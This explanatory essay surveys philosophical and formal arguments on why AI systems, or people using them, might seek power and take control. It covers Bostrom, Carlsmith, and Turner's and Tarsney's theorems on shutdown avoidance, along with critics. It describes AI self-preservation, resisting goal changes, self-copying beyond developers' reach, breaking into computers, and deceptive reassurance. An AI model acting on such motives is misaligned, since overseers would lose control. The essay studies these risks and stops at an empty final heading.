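# Why a powerful AI, or the people who direct it, might try to take control

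## What seeking power means, and the motives for it

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "takeover" for an event in which one agent, or a small group, gains lasting control over a society against the will of the rest. The agent might be an AI system, or it might be a president, general or company founder who uses AI systems to do work that once took thousands of willing supporters. Even leading AI scientists disagree about how seriously to take this. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that, of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a major prize in computing, Yann LeCun has called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

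Much of the dispute is about what future systems will be able to do. But a takeover also requires a motive. A person or an AI has to want control, either for its own sake or because it would help them get something else. Philosophers studied such motives in people long before there were computers, and much of what they worked out also applies to machines.

### Power to and power over

In most writing on AI risk, power is the ability to affect what happens. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) says more precisely, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make outcomes more probable than it could before. A person with a car can reach every place a walker can, and many others. Money, energy and computing hardware similarly increase power, because they help with almost anything their owner might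 decide to do. How much power an agent has does not depend on what it wants, so the driver has more power than the walker even if both plan to stay at home.

Power over others is the ability to decide what other agents do or can do. Bales calls the general ability "power-to" and the ability to direct people "power-over". By his test, one person has power over another if they can get the other to do something that the other would not otherwise have done. They don't have to use this ability to have power, so a master who never gives an order still has it.

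Someone can have power over people without disempowering them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and to benefit their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team. Bales therefore uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over another person, which does disempower that person.

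Power over others is often a route to power in general. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes counted servants and friends among a man's powers because their strength adds to his own. But an agent can have a great deal of power without taking any from the people around it. Tarsney gives the example of a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed different toppings, the others would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza order at the same time.

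By Bales's test, each diner has some power over the others, since each could get them to eat anchovies they would never have ordered. But it is hard to see this power as domination, or as illegitimate, because the diners all defer to one another and any of them can stop by saying no. They would lose that ability to refuse if one diner chose the toppings at gunpoint, but they keep it in Tarsney's story.

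Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want incompatible things and neither side will give way. If two diners are sharing a pizza, and one wants anchovies while the other detests them, the first has the power to get her pizza only if the second lacks the power to prevent it. Seeking more power then also means seeking to leave someone else with less. Scarcity can have the same effect even when people don't disagree about the outcome. Bales points out that someone who buys up or steals the few easily reached deposits of a mineral leaves less for everybody else, whereas a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and powerful while giving other people healthier and freer lives.

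Bales rebuts a quick argument that because one party's power is always another's loss, and AI systems will gain power, humans must lose it. The first premise is true of power as domination, but the usual case for the second concerns power as the ability to get things done. The conclusion doesn't follow because the two premises use "power" in different senses. Anyone who expects AI to disempower people therefore has to explain how AI systems' greater ability to get things done would cause humans to lose power in the first sense.

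### Takeover, concentration and legitimacy

Concentration of power is a broader term than takeover. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar uses it to mean a world where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Capturing one institution would not be enough, since no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of those decisions. A group that seized a capital would still face foreign states, and quite possibly firms and provinces it did not control.

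Power can also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Hadshar describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that obtains three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing AI and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, its systems and those of one other firm draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members read. The executives could take over the council openly, but they do not need to. The other members do not know what is happening, so whether this counts as a takeover depends on how one reads "against the will of the rest". The label seems fair if they would object on finding out.

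Bales separates domination from two further losses. In "incapacitation", people lose the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. In "disenfranchisement", humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines humans living well and governing themselves on Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation in which humans have no say. Because he treats disenfranchisement as a loss to the species, a human dictator would not cause it, since a human would still be in charge. The difference might be slight for the billions of people with no voice under that dictator.

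Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power over others illegitimate, but he says one plausible factor is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without regard for those interests.

Power becomes illegitimate when its holder escapes the control of those entitled to stop them. An elected head of government has far more power over the citizens than any of them has over her, but she holds it under rules she cannot set aside. Courts can strike down her orders, the legislature can refuse her money, and voters can dismiss her. If a general ignores a court's order to send his troops back to barracks, his power is illegitimate from then on, even if he means well, commands fewer people than she does, and has the same soldiers and weapons as before the ruling. The elected leader's power would also become illegitimate if she cancelled the next election.

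A dominant firm is harder to classify. If it won its customers with a better product and they can still go elsewhere, its size takes nothing from them. But if it becomes the only supplier of something everyone needs, and pays so large a share of the taxes that no official dares to regulate it, it has escaped every check, possibly without breaking a law. Hadshar describes a similar future, in which AI companies provide most of the government's revenue and elections continue, but the government mostly serves the companies.

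Benefiting people does not settle whether an AI system dominates them. Suppose a system gains power over people by paying them for their labour, only because their work serves its own ends. On one reading of Allen's account, this is not domination as long as the workers benefit. Bales thinks it is still domination, and that one must weigh its harm against the wages.

### Goals, and whose they are

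A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. If a man saves money so that he can live by the sea, having the money is an instrumental goal and living by the sea is a final goal.

Researchers who say an AI system has a goal usually mean only that it selects actions on the basis that they promote some result. Some philosophers reply that the system must also "give a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase, and that only a creature with a body and a place in a social world can do so. Bales thinks this objection deserves some weight but doubts that it is decisive, because a system might pursue a result effectively enough to cause trouble even if it doesn't care in Haugeland's sense.

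A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended, in ways they would object to. For example, a bank might want a program that earns steady returns within the law, but training might produce one that pursues money with no limit on the amount, the time or the method. That program might behave well for months, until it had a chance to make more by fraud.

The operators of an AI system are the people who direct it, such as an official who commands a fleet of military drones. A system that faithfully follows its operator can still be used for a takeover if the operator wants one. Misalignment would then be an obstacle to the operator's plan, and Hadshar notes that a person who hopes to seize power with AI has reason to hesitate if the AI might turn on them.

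### Four reasons to want control

The most discussed reason for seeking control is that it helps achieve other goals. Hobbes gave an early version of this idea in the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that people have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He thought they seek more power because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without it, and not always because they hope for greater pleasures or could never be content with a moderate share. Kings, who have the most power, therefore try to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

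The thirteenth chapter, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, explains why security is so hard to achieve. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or in league with others. Whoever plants a good field must expect a band of neighbours to come and take it, and the new owners then face the same danger. Hobbes argued that the reasonable course is to strike first, and to master other people until no one is left who is powerful enough to be a threat. Even peaceable people have to do this, because a few enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, and anyone who only defends himself will eventually be overcome.

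This motive depends on insecurity, so an agent that nobody could threaten would have no such reason to keep expanding. Hobbes also thought the motive ends once an agent is secure. The secure kings in his eleventh chapter go on to want fame, ease or flattery, but those are new desires. An AI system with a goal could be insecure in Hobbes's sense. Bales gives two reasons why such a system might seek power over humans: it could use their labour, and humans who act freely might switch it off or build a competitor.

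He adds that both reasons hold only in a middle range of ability, which he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not control people, and a very strong one might have little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. Even within this range, a violent seizure makes sense only if it would serve the system better than trade. Trade often involves smaller losses, since people under attack would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled. But a system whose goal has no upper limit might take the resources people live on even if it neither needed nor feared them. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals, and he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. The more general claim, that some instrumental goals such as power serve a very wide range of final goals, is called instrumental convergence.

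An agent may also want control for its own sake, as Hobbes's conquerors do when they take pleasure in contemplating their own power. One could distinguish them from people who seek power only out of anxiety by offering a guarantee of everything power would bring them, on condition that they give up ruling. The anxious person should accept. There is less to go on for AI systems. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think a built-in attraction to seeking power just as likely as a built-in aversion. Knowing how developers trained a particular system could give us reason to think either one more likely.

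Some agents want control so that they can do harm. Hadshar thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power will have other bad traits, and that some might actively want to hurt others; psychologists study several such traits together as the "dark tetrad". Control is a means for these people too, but they differ from the others in how they would act once they had it. A ruler who represses people out of fear has less reason to do so once his position is safe, and Hadshar allows that absolute security might therefore make a regime less brutal. But a ruler who acts from spite still wants to hurt people when he is secure, and he no longer has to fear that doing so will lead to his overthrow.

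Finally, an agent may be wrong about what control will bring. A man might seize a state because he expects gratitude and order, and get conspiracies and an empty treasury. Hobbes's definition of a man's power as his present means to "some future apparent Good" allows for this error, because what appears good may turn out not to be. He also described the people most prone to it. He thought that people with a high opinion of their own wisdom in government are disposed to ambition, and that those who judge their abilities by flattery, or by one lucky success, rush into dangerous ventures and try to back out when the danger arrives.

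The same act can come from any of these motives. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders AI-run security forces to occupy the building where officials count the votes. He may fear that his successor will put him on trial, or he may love the office too much to give it up. He may have waited years to punish his enemies, or he may sincerely but wrongly believe that the country will fall apart without him. An AI system that copies itself onto computers beyond its developers' reach could also be acting from any of these motives. It might need to keep running to finish a task, or training might have given it a preference for being in control. It might have a goal that involves hurting someone, or it might falsely believe that its developers would approve.

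An observer could not tell these motives apart on the day, and they can mix, as when a frightened ruler comes to enjoy ruling. They differ in what might have prevented the act. A credible promise of immunity could be enough for the president who fears a trial, but it would mean little to the one who loves the office, and the one who wants revenge would use the immunity to take revenge. The president who wrongly believes the country needs him might still leave office if somebody he trusts shows him that it can manage without him.

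## The argument that power is useful for almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI, whatever its design, to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such a system would study and improve its own workings, protect itself from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

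The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file their tax returns because failing to do so would interfere with most of the other things they want, not because they feel an urge to file. He called an instrumental value "convergent" if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values.

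Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't infer much about a machine's final goal from how intelligent it is. He thought convergence would still let us predict some of its behavior. In one of his examples, an AI system's only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Its own survival isn't part of that goal, but it will count more sand if it is still running tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with the goal of counting seashells would leave the sand uncounted. The more intelligent the system is, the more likely it is to recognize these reasons.

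Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to avoid losing one copy if another will pursue the same goal. He thought that for such software, preserving the goal is more basic than preserving any particular machine.

### From usefulness to catastrophe

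An AI could find power useful without ever doing much harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the further steps that would lead from useful power to disaster. His argument has six premises about what will be true by 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it hold:

1. Developers can build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems make plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
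2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation they would meet in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
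6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise in an argument like this lowers the probability that all of them are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all of them together about 26 per cent. Carlsmith put the combined probability at about 5 per cent in April 2021, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

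These premises cover only cases where AI systems seek power against their designers' intentions, so they leave out a general whose loyal AI helps him seize the capital. The claim that power is useful still applies to him, because controlling the state would help him with many of his goals.

Instrumental convergence matters most for the third and fourth premises. If power helps with nearly every goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal for which power doesn't help, and a system whose goals are wrong in some other way will tend to seek power as well. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This flaw could do serious damage, but it doesn't threaten the whole future. The system becomes much more dangerous if it breaks into other computers to plan its deliveries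 better, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid.

Carlsmith treats whether flawed systems will do such things as an empirical question. The grid AI might never consider plans that involve seizing computers, or those plans might score very low against its goals. But he thinks it would be hard to ensure that the AI never considers them. Each time it planned for its goal, it would have to overlook that power would help, even though it understood the world well enough to see this.

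Carlsmith also gives an example of software learning to use resources without being rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to reach the ramp first and lock it in place. They had little use for the ramp themselves, but they did better when the seekers couldn't use it. Carlsmith points out that nobody was trying to discourage the agents from grabbing objects, and that the experimenters probably wanted to see whether they would learn to use tools. The game is therefore weak evidence about systems that developers train to leave other people's resources alone.

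### The objection that machines did not evolve

Some critics think this argument projects human nature onto machines. Carlsmith cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, and a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, for the view that people seek power because natural selection often favoured those who did. AI systems do not share that history. Pinker adds that intelligent agents need not become "ruthless conquistadors", and gives women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect.

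The objection gives good reason to doubt that AI systems will enjoy ruling for its own sake, as Hobbes's conquerors did. But it does not address the argument of Omohundro and Bostrom, who never claimed that machines will seek power because humans do. The machine that counts sand has a reason to stay switched on even though it does not fear death or care about rank.

Pinker's example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most people of either sex don't try to dominate others, but Carlsmith thinks this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Their rivals are about as capable as they are, the law punishes many ways of gaining power, and their consciences rule out others. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and rarely succeeds, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Similarly, how people behave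 when power is hard to gain does not tell us how they, or an AI, would behave if gaining it became easy.

A better version of the objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, can train specifically for systems that leave power alone, and this may turn out to be easy. Carlsmith takes this seriously. He notes that most people seldom even think of murder as a means to their ends, which could be seen as a success for moral training. He replies that murder hardly ever serves most people's ends, and he expects that people in lawless places, where it more often would, consider it more often. If he is right, a habit of ignoring certain plans might not last once those plans became useful, but the history of our species does not settle what training can do.

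### A vote among reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace this informal debate with a proof. They recall an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. To show that such behaviour follows from the structure of the situation and not from human habits of thought, they needed exact definitions of "power" and "most goals".

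They model the world as a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the action takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function, which stands for the agent's goal, gives every state a number. The agent acts optimally if it collects as much reward as possible over time, where a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ of what it would count for now. The power an agent has in state *s* is then

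$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here V\* is the total reward that an optimal agent with reward function R would collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer change it. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent has a lot of power in a state if it could do well from there on average across many possible goals.

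The main example has a left room, a right room and a shutdown state. From the starting point the agent can go to any of the three, and it can never come back. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. The right room has two corners, and the agent can stay in either. The left room also has two corners, but the agent can stay in only one. If it visits the other, it has to return on the next step.

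Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent in a corner of the right room can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. So shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the right room has a power of 2/3. In the left room, the agent can collect the second corner's reward only every other step, and the room's power is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

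These figures depend on the assumption about random rewards. If we were certain that an agent wanted to be shut down, we would have to say that it has the most power when it is off. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most reward functions" in a way that does not depend on any one such assumption. They take a reward function and reassign its values among the states in every possible way, then count how many of the resulting versions make each action the better one. One action is better for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, it comes out better in at least as many versions as the other action does.

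Suppose the agent in the example cares only about its average reward in the very long run, and its reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. The example has eight states, so there are eight such functions. Three of them reward the starting point or the entrance to a room, where the agent cannot remain, so its long-run average is the same whatever it does. Of the other five, one makes shutdown the best outcome, two make the left room best, and two make the right room best. Each room is therefore best under twice as many of these reward functions as shutdown is.

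The rooms tie in this case, which the definition allows, but going left can never be better under more reward functions than going right. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the two rooms gives one that makes going right better, because everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right. Swapping does not always work in the other direction, because in the right room the agent can settle in either corner.

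Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because it leaves an agent with only one possible future, while the alternatives leave it with several. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, that agents maximising long-run average reward tend not to remain forever in any one given state. A robot, for example, would tend not to stand forever on one particular spot in a room, though it might well roll across it. Shutdown differs from such a spot because the agent cannot leave, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering. They make the same point with the video game Pac-Man, where a wrong turn lets a ghost end the game and every other direction leads to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

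"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" infers that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. It also conjectures that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. That conjecture is unproven, and the paper acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. The theorems are about perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can fully observe, and real systems are rarely optimal. Developers also choose rewards with some care rather than at random.

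Even within the model, the action that gains more power is not always optimal for most agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to only 2/3, yet the first is optimal for just a third of agents and the second for two thirds. The same numbers would arise for travellers choosing between a hub with roads to three towns and a shorter road that serves only two of them. The hub gives them more options, but two in three travellers prefer one of the towns on the shorter road and would reach it sooner that way.

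### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards that add up step by step, or on a particular kind of world. His agents can value final outcomes in any way, but he assumes that they maximise expected utility, which means they give each outcome a number and choose the plan with the highest average, weighted by probability.

Suppose an agent faces a series of choices and chance events. A complete plan, covering every choice the agent might face, gives each final outcome a certain probability, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. To make his idea of power exact, Tarsney compares two positions by comparing the sets of all lotteries the agent could get from each, depending on the plan it adopts.

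He then asks what an agent with a randomly generated goal would choose. The random process must treat all outcomes alike and allow every kind of goal except indifference between all outcomes. Because he assumes very little else, any prediction that follows should hold even for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals.

In the simplest case, which Tarsney calls inclusion, one position gives more power than another because it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose travellers can choose between two free rail passes, one for the northern lines and one for the whole country. The 40 per cent who want to go south will all take the national pass. If the rest, who want to go north, toss a coin, another 30 per cent will take it too, making 70 per cent in total. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is always more likely than not to choose the more powerful position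 in this sense, because at least some agents will like an extra lottery best and the others lose nothing by having it available. But this is only a tendency, since the travellers heading north have no reason to pay even a penny more for the national pass.

Interiority is more demanding. Position A has more power than position B in this sense if an agent in A could get any lottery available in B, and could also shift a little of that lottery's probability from any outcome to any other. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing hardware come close to giving an agent this ability. Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In B, the only available lottery gives each outcome a probability of one third, so the agent's expected utility is 0.5. In A, it can also move 0.1 of probability from the worst outcome to the best, which raises its expected utility to 0.6. Any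 agent that prefers some outcomes to others could gain in this way. Tarsney can therefore prove that all such agents will choose A with probability 1.

It also follows that they will take risks to get it. The agent in this example would accept a risk of just under one in six of being left with only its worst outcome, in return for a chance to reach the stronger position. With inclusion alone, only some agents would take a risk.

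Several goals on Bostrom's list fit these definitions, at least roughly. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survived, it could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it could get many others too. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't.

Almost every real choice closes off something that the alternative would have left open, and then neither inclusion nor interiority can rank the two. Tarsney therefore also tries looser versions, in which he relabels the outcomes before comparing the sets, much as Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards. Under one of these versions, the more powerful position is still the likelier choice. Under simple inclusion after relabelling, it need not be, as he shows with an example that has three outcomes. Going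 up gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, which give the same outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lower path has more options, but the extra one only shifts more probability from the first outcome to the second, which doesn't attract agents who prefer the first. Those agents go up and agents with the opposite preference go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

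### Two positions that no ranking can order

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can give every position a number that predicts which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His counterexample is easiest to see with four possible outcomes.

In one position, the agent can rule out any one of four outcomes, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and wants to avoid the fourth prefers the first position, where it can rule out the fourth and get an expected utility of 1. In the second position, the best it can do is raise one of the outcomes it likes, which leaves a 1/6 chance of the one it wants to avoid. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second position, where it can give that outcome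 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

| | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

So neither position is simply more powerful than the other. Most agents will choose the first if most are easy to please, and the second if most are hard to please. If we know nothing about their goals, we can't predict which they will choose. Any definition of power will either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict what agents with unknown goals tend to choose.

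Many realistic choices for an AI resemble this example. Leaving people in charge might protect it against a few very bad outcomes, such as a war in which everybody loses, while seizing power might improve its odds of reaching its most preferred outcome. To predict its choice, we would need to know something about its goals. Tarsney thinks this is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little need to trade one ability for another.

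### Useful is not the same as pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that the usual argument conflates several claims. One is that power would help agents with many different goals. Another is that many agents will therefore seek it. A much stronger claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they will seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

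A person can be sure that money would help with many of their goals and still not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. They may also care about other people, fairness and the rule of law, and refuse to set these aside for a large gain. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. So even if an AI wants some power, it may not want enough to disempower everyone else.

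Tarsney's theorems do connect usefulness with pursuit, since they predict what agents will choose, but they don't refute Thorstad's main objection. They don't predict that Thorstad will rob the bank. A successful robbery would give him money but take away any chance of a life in which he has never robbed anyone. If he values that life, the robbery removes something he wants from his set of lotteries, and interiority does not apply. Tarsney also admits that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, in which case no theorem can guarantee what it will do.

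A defender of the argument could answer that a misaligned AI would lack human scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is technically misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to place far too little weight on people losing control, or care about something else so much that it outweighed this loss. He grants that training can instil the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and he thinks training on a wide range of human knowledge makes such mistakes less likely.

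Thorstad tested this by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o answered that it would not do this, because its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

The answer counts against the old picture of a genie that takes every instruction literally, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. Carlsmith had already argued that the main difficulty is getting an AI to pursue what people want for its own sake, and that an AI could understand what they want without caring about it. A system that planned to infect everybody would also have a reason to give the same reassuring answer, and Thorstad himself notes that misaligned systems may have an incentive to deceive us.

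He also objects that Turner's theorem does not explain why an AI would want to disempower humanity in the first place. The theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, which an AI would do if it already had a plan that people wanted to stop. This does help to answer those who say that we could simply switch a dangerous system off.

### Would a takeover keep options open?

One could try to fill this gap by arguing that an agent that likes to keep its options open will want to take control so that no one else can close them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines this idea in *Instrumental Divergence*. As Thorstad reports, Gallow agrees that highly intelligent agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options, but doubts that disempowering people would be such a choice. Disempowering people might close some options by leaving the AI with fewer other agents to deal with. An agent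 can also want to have an option without wanting to make it as certain as possible that the option will remain.

Gallow also warned against definitions that make the claim trivial. If power just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, and we have learned nothing about what an AI would do. Tarsney has a fair answer. His definition does not mention the agent's ends, and he derives from it the non-obvious result that agents will run risks to reach a stronger position.

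He has no such answer to the point about takeover. In his terms, an AI that seized control would gain many lotteries, but it might lose every one that includes a future in which people had governed themselves throughout. Whether this counts as a loss depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. If only the final state of the world matters, an AI with total control loses no outcomes, because it could always hand government back. But if it also matters how the world got there, the AI can't undo the takeover. An AI that wanted people to run their own affairs would probably care how the world got there, and then neither inclusion nor interiority would rank a takeover above leaving people in charge.

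### Dreamland and relabelled values

Thorstad also criticizes the method of counting reward functions. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could be some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of Turner's rooms, so by the same theorem, going there is best under most reward functions. If Dreamland has a hundred states, and we count only the simple reward functions that give 1 to a single state, going to Dreamland is best under a hundred of them and going to one of the two rooms is best under only four.

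Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then developers could easily remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland and letting them go there to count sheep. Turner and colleagues could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and would not care how many there were. Thorstad finds this reply sensible, but it gives up the method of counting states, which is what made shutdown look so unattractive. If a hundred kinds of sheep-counting are no better than being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would prefer.

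Tarsney's looser definitions have a similar problem when they allow relabelling, because an agent in Dreamland then counts as having at least as much power as an agent in either room. His original definitions avoid this. The outcomes available from counting sheep don't overlap with those available in the rooms, so neither set includes the other and the theory makes no prediction. His argument about survival doesn't rely on counting states either. An agent that stays on can usually choose to do nothing, and so get whatever it would have got by shutting down. Tarsney's approach improves on Turner's here, though partly by predicting less.

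Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the corners of the left room at 2 and the corners of the right room at 1. It will shut itself down. Most shuffled versions of these values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffled versions are evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

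Shuffling an agent's values often produces values it was never likely to have. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us a man who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad did not turn out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, most of the shuffled versions of his values would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI could harm people in a thousand ways and leave them alone in only a few, but that does not show that training is likely to give it harmful goals.

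Tarsney's result about interiority avoids this objection because its proof applies to every agent with any preferences and needs no shuffling. If an AI can get extra computing power without giving anything up and with no side effects, it will prefer to have it, however it was trained. But the result covers only the rare cases in which an agent gives up nothing. For the rest, Tarsney assumes goals that are equally likely to favour any outcome, and he says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Those goals could make a system uninterested in power, or be good enough that its power would do no harm.

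He adds that exact figures may not matter much, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad would ask where the 50 per cent comes from. Neither shuffling rewards nor a theorem about agents with unknown goals can establish that figure. To estimate it, somebody would have to find out what goals training actually produces, and how strongly a system holds them when it has a chance to gain power.

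## When an attempt to take control would pay

Thorstad would not rob a bank, however useful the money would be. To predict this, we would need to know how much he likes his life, how he feels about threatening a cashier, how likely he thinks he is to succeed and how much he fears prison. Carlsmith came to think that writers on AI risk, including himself, had neglected such questions and had inferred too quickly from the usefulness of power that an AI would try to take over. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he set out the conditions under which an attempt would be rational by the AI's own standards, and he revised them in a February 2025 essay.

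### What the agent must be like

Some of the conditions concern planning. An AI has to be able to compare plans, choose one for its likely results and carry it out, and this planning has to drive what the AI does. A language model can, for example, write a decent business plan without choosing any of the words for their effect on a business. The AI also has to stick to its plan. People who resolve to go to the gym every day often don't, and an AI that dropped its plan halfway for some other priority would make little progress toward taking control.

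The AI also has to think of taking over. If someone asks you to fetch a coffee, you probably don't consider seizing the world to make sure you get it, and you would reject the idea if you did. Carlsmith contrasts this with a man without a conscience who never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour, although he would find the robbery well worth it. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on a lapse like that, because people would be safe only as long as a very intelligent system kept making the same mistake.

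The remaining conditions are that the agent cares about causing some result in the world, and that it cares about a period long enough to seize power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to break into other computers, even if they would help. The result need not be a final goal. An AI that only wanted to act in ways an ideal judge would approve of could still find power useful if the judge would approve of curing a disease.

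Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee has to plan, persist and get results. He is less sure about the time horizon. Few customers want an AI that makes as much money as possible over all time, though some might ask one to help a company grow for five years. Training could also produce a long horizon by accident, for instance if a system learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future. The head of a company already meets nearly all the conditions, though he may never have considered a coup.

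### The chance of success an agent needs

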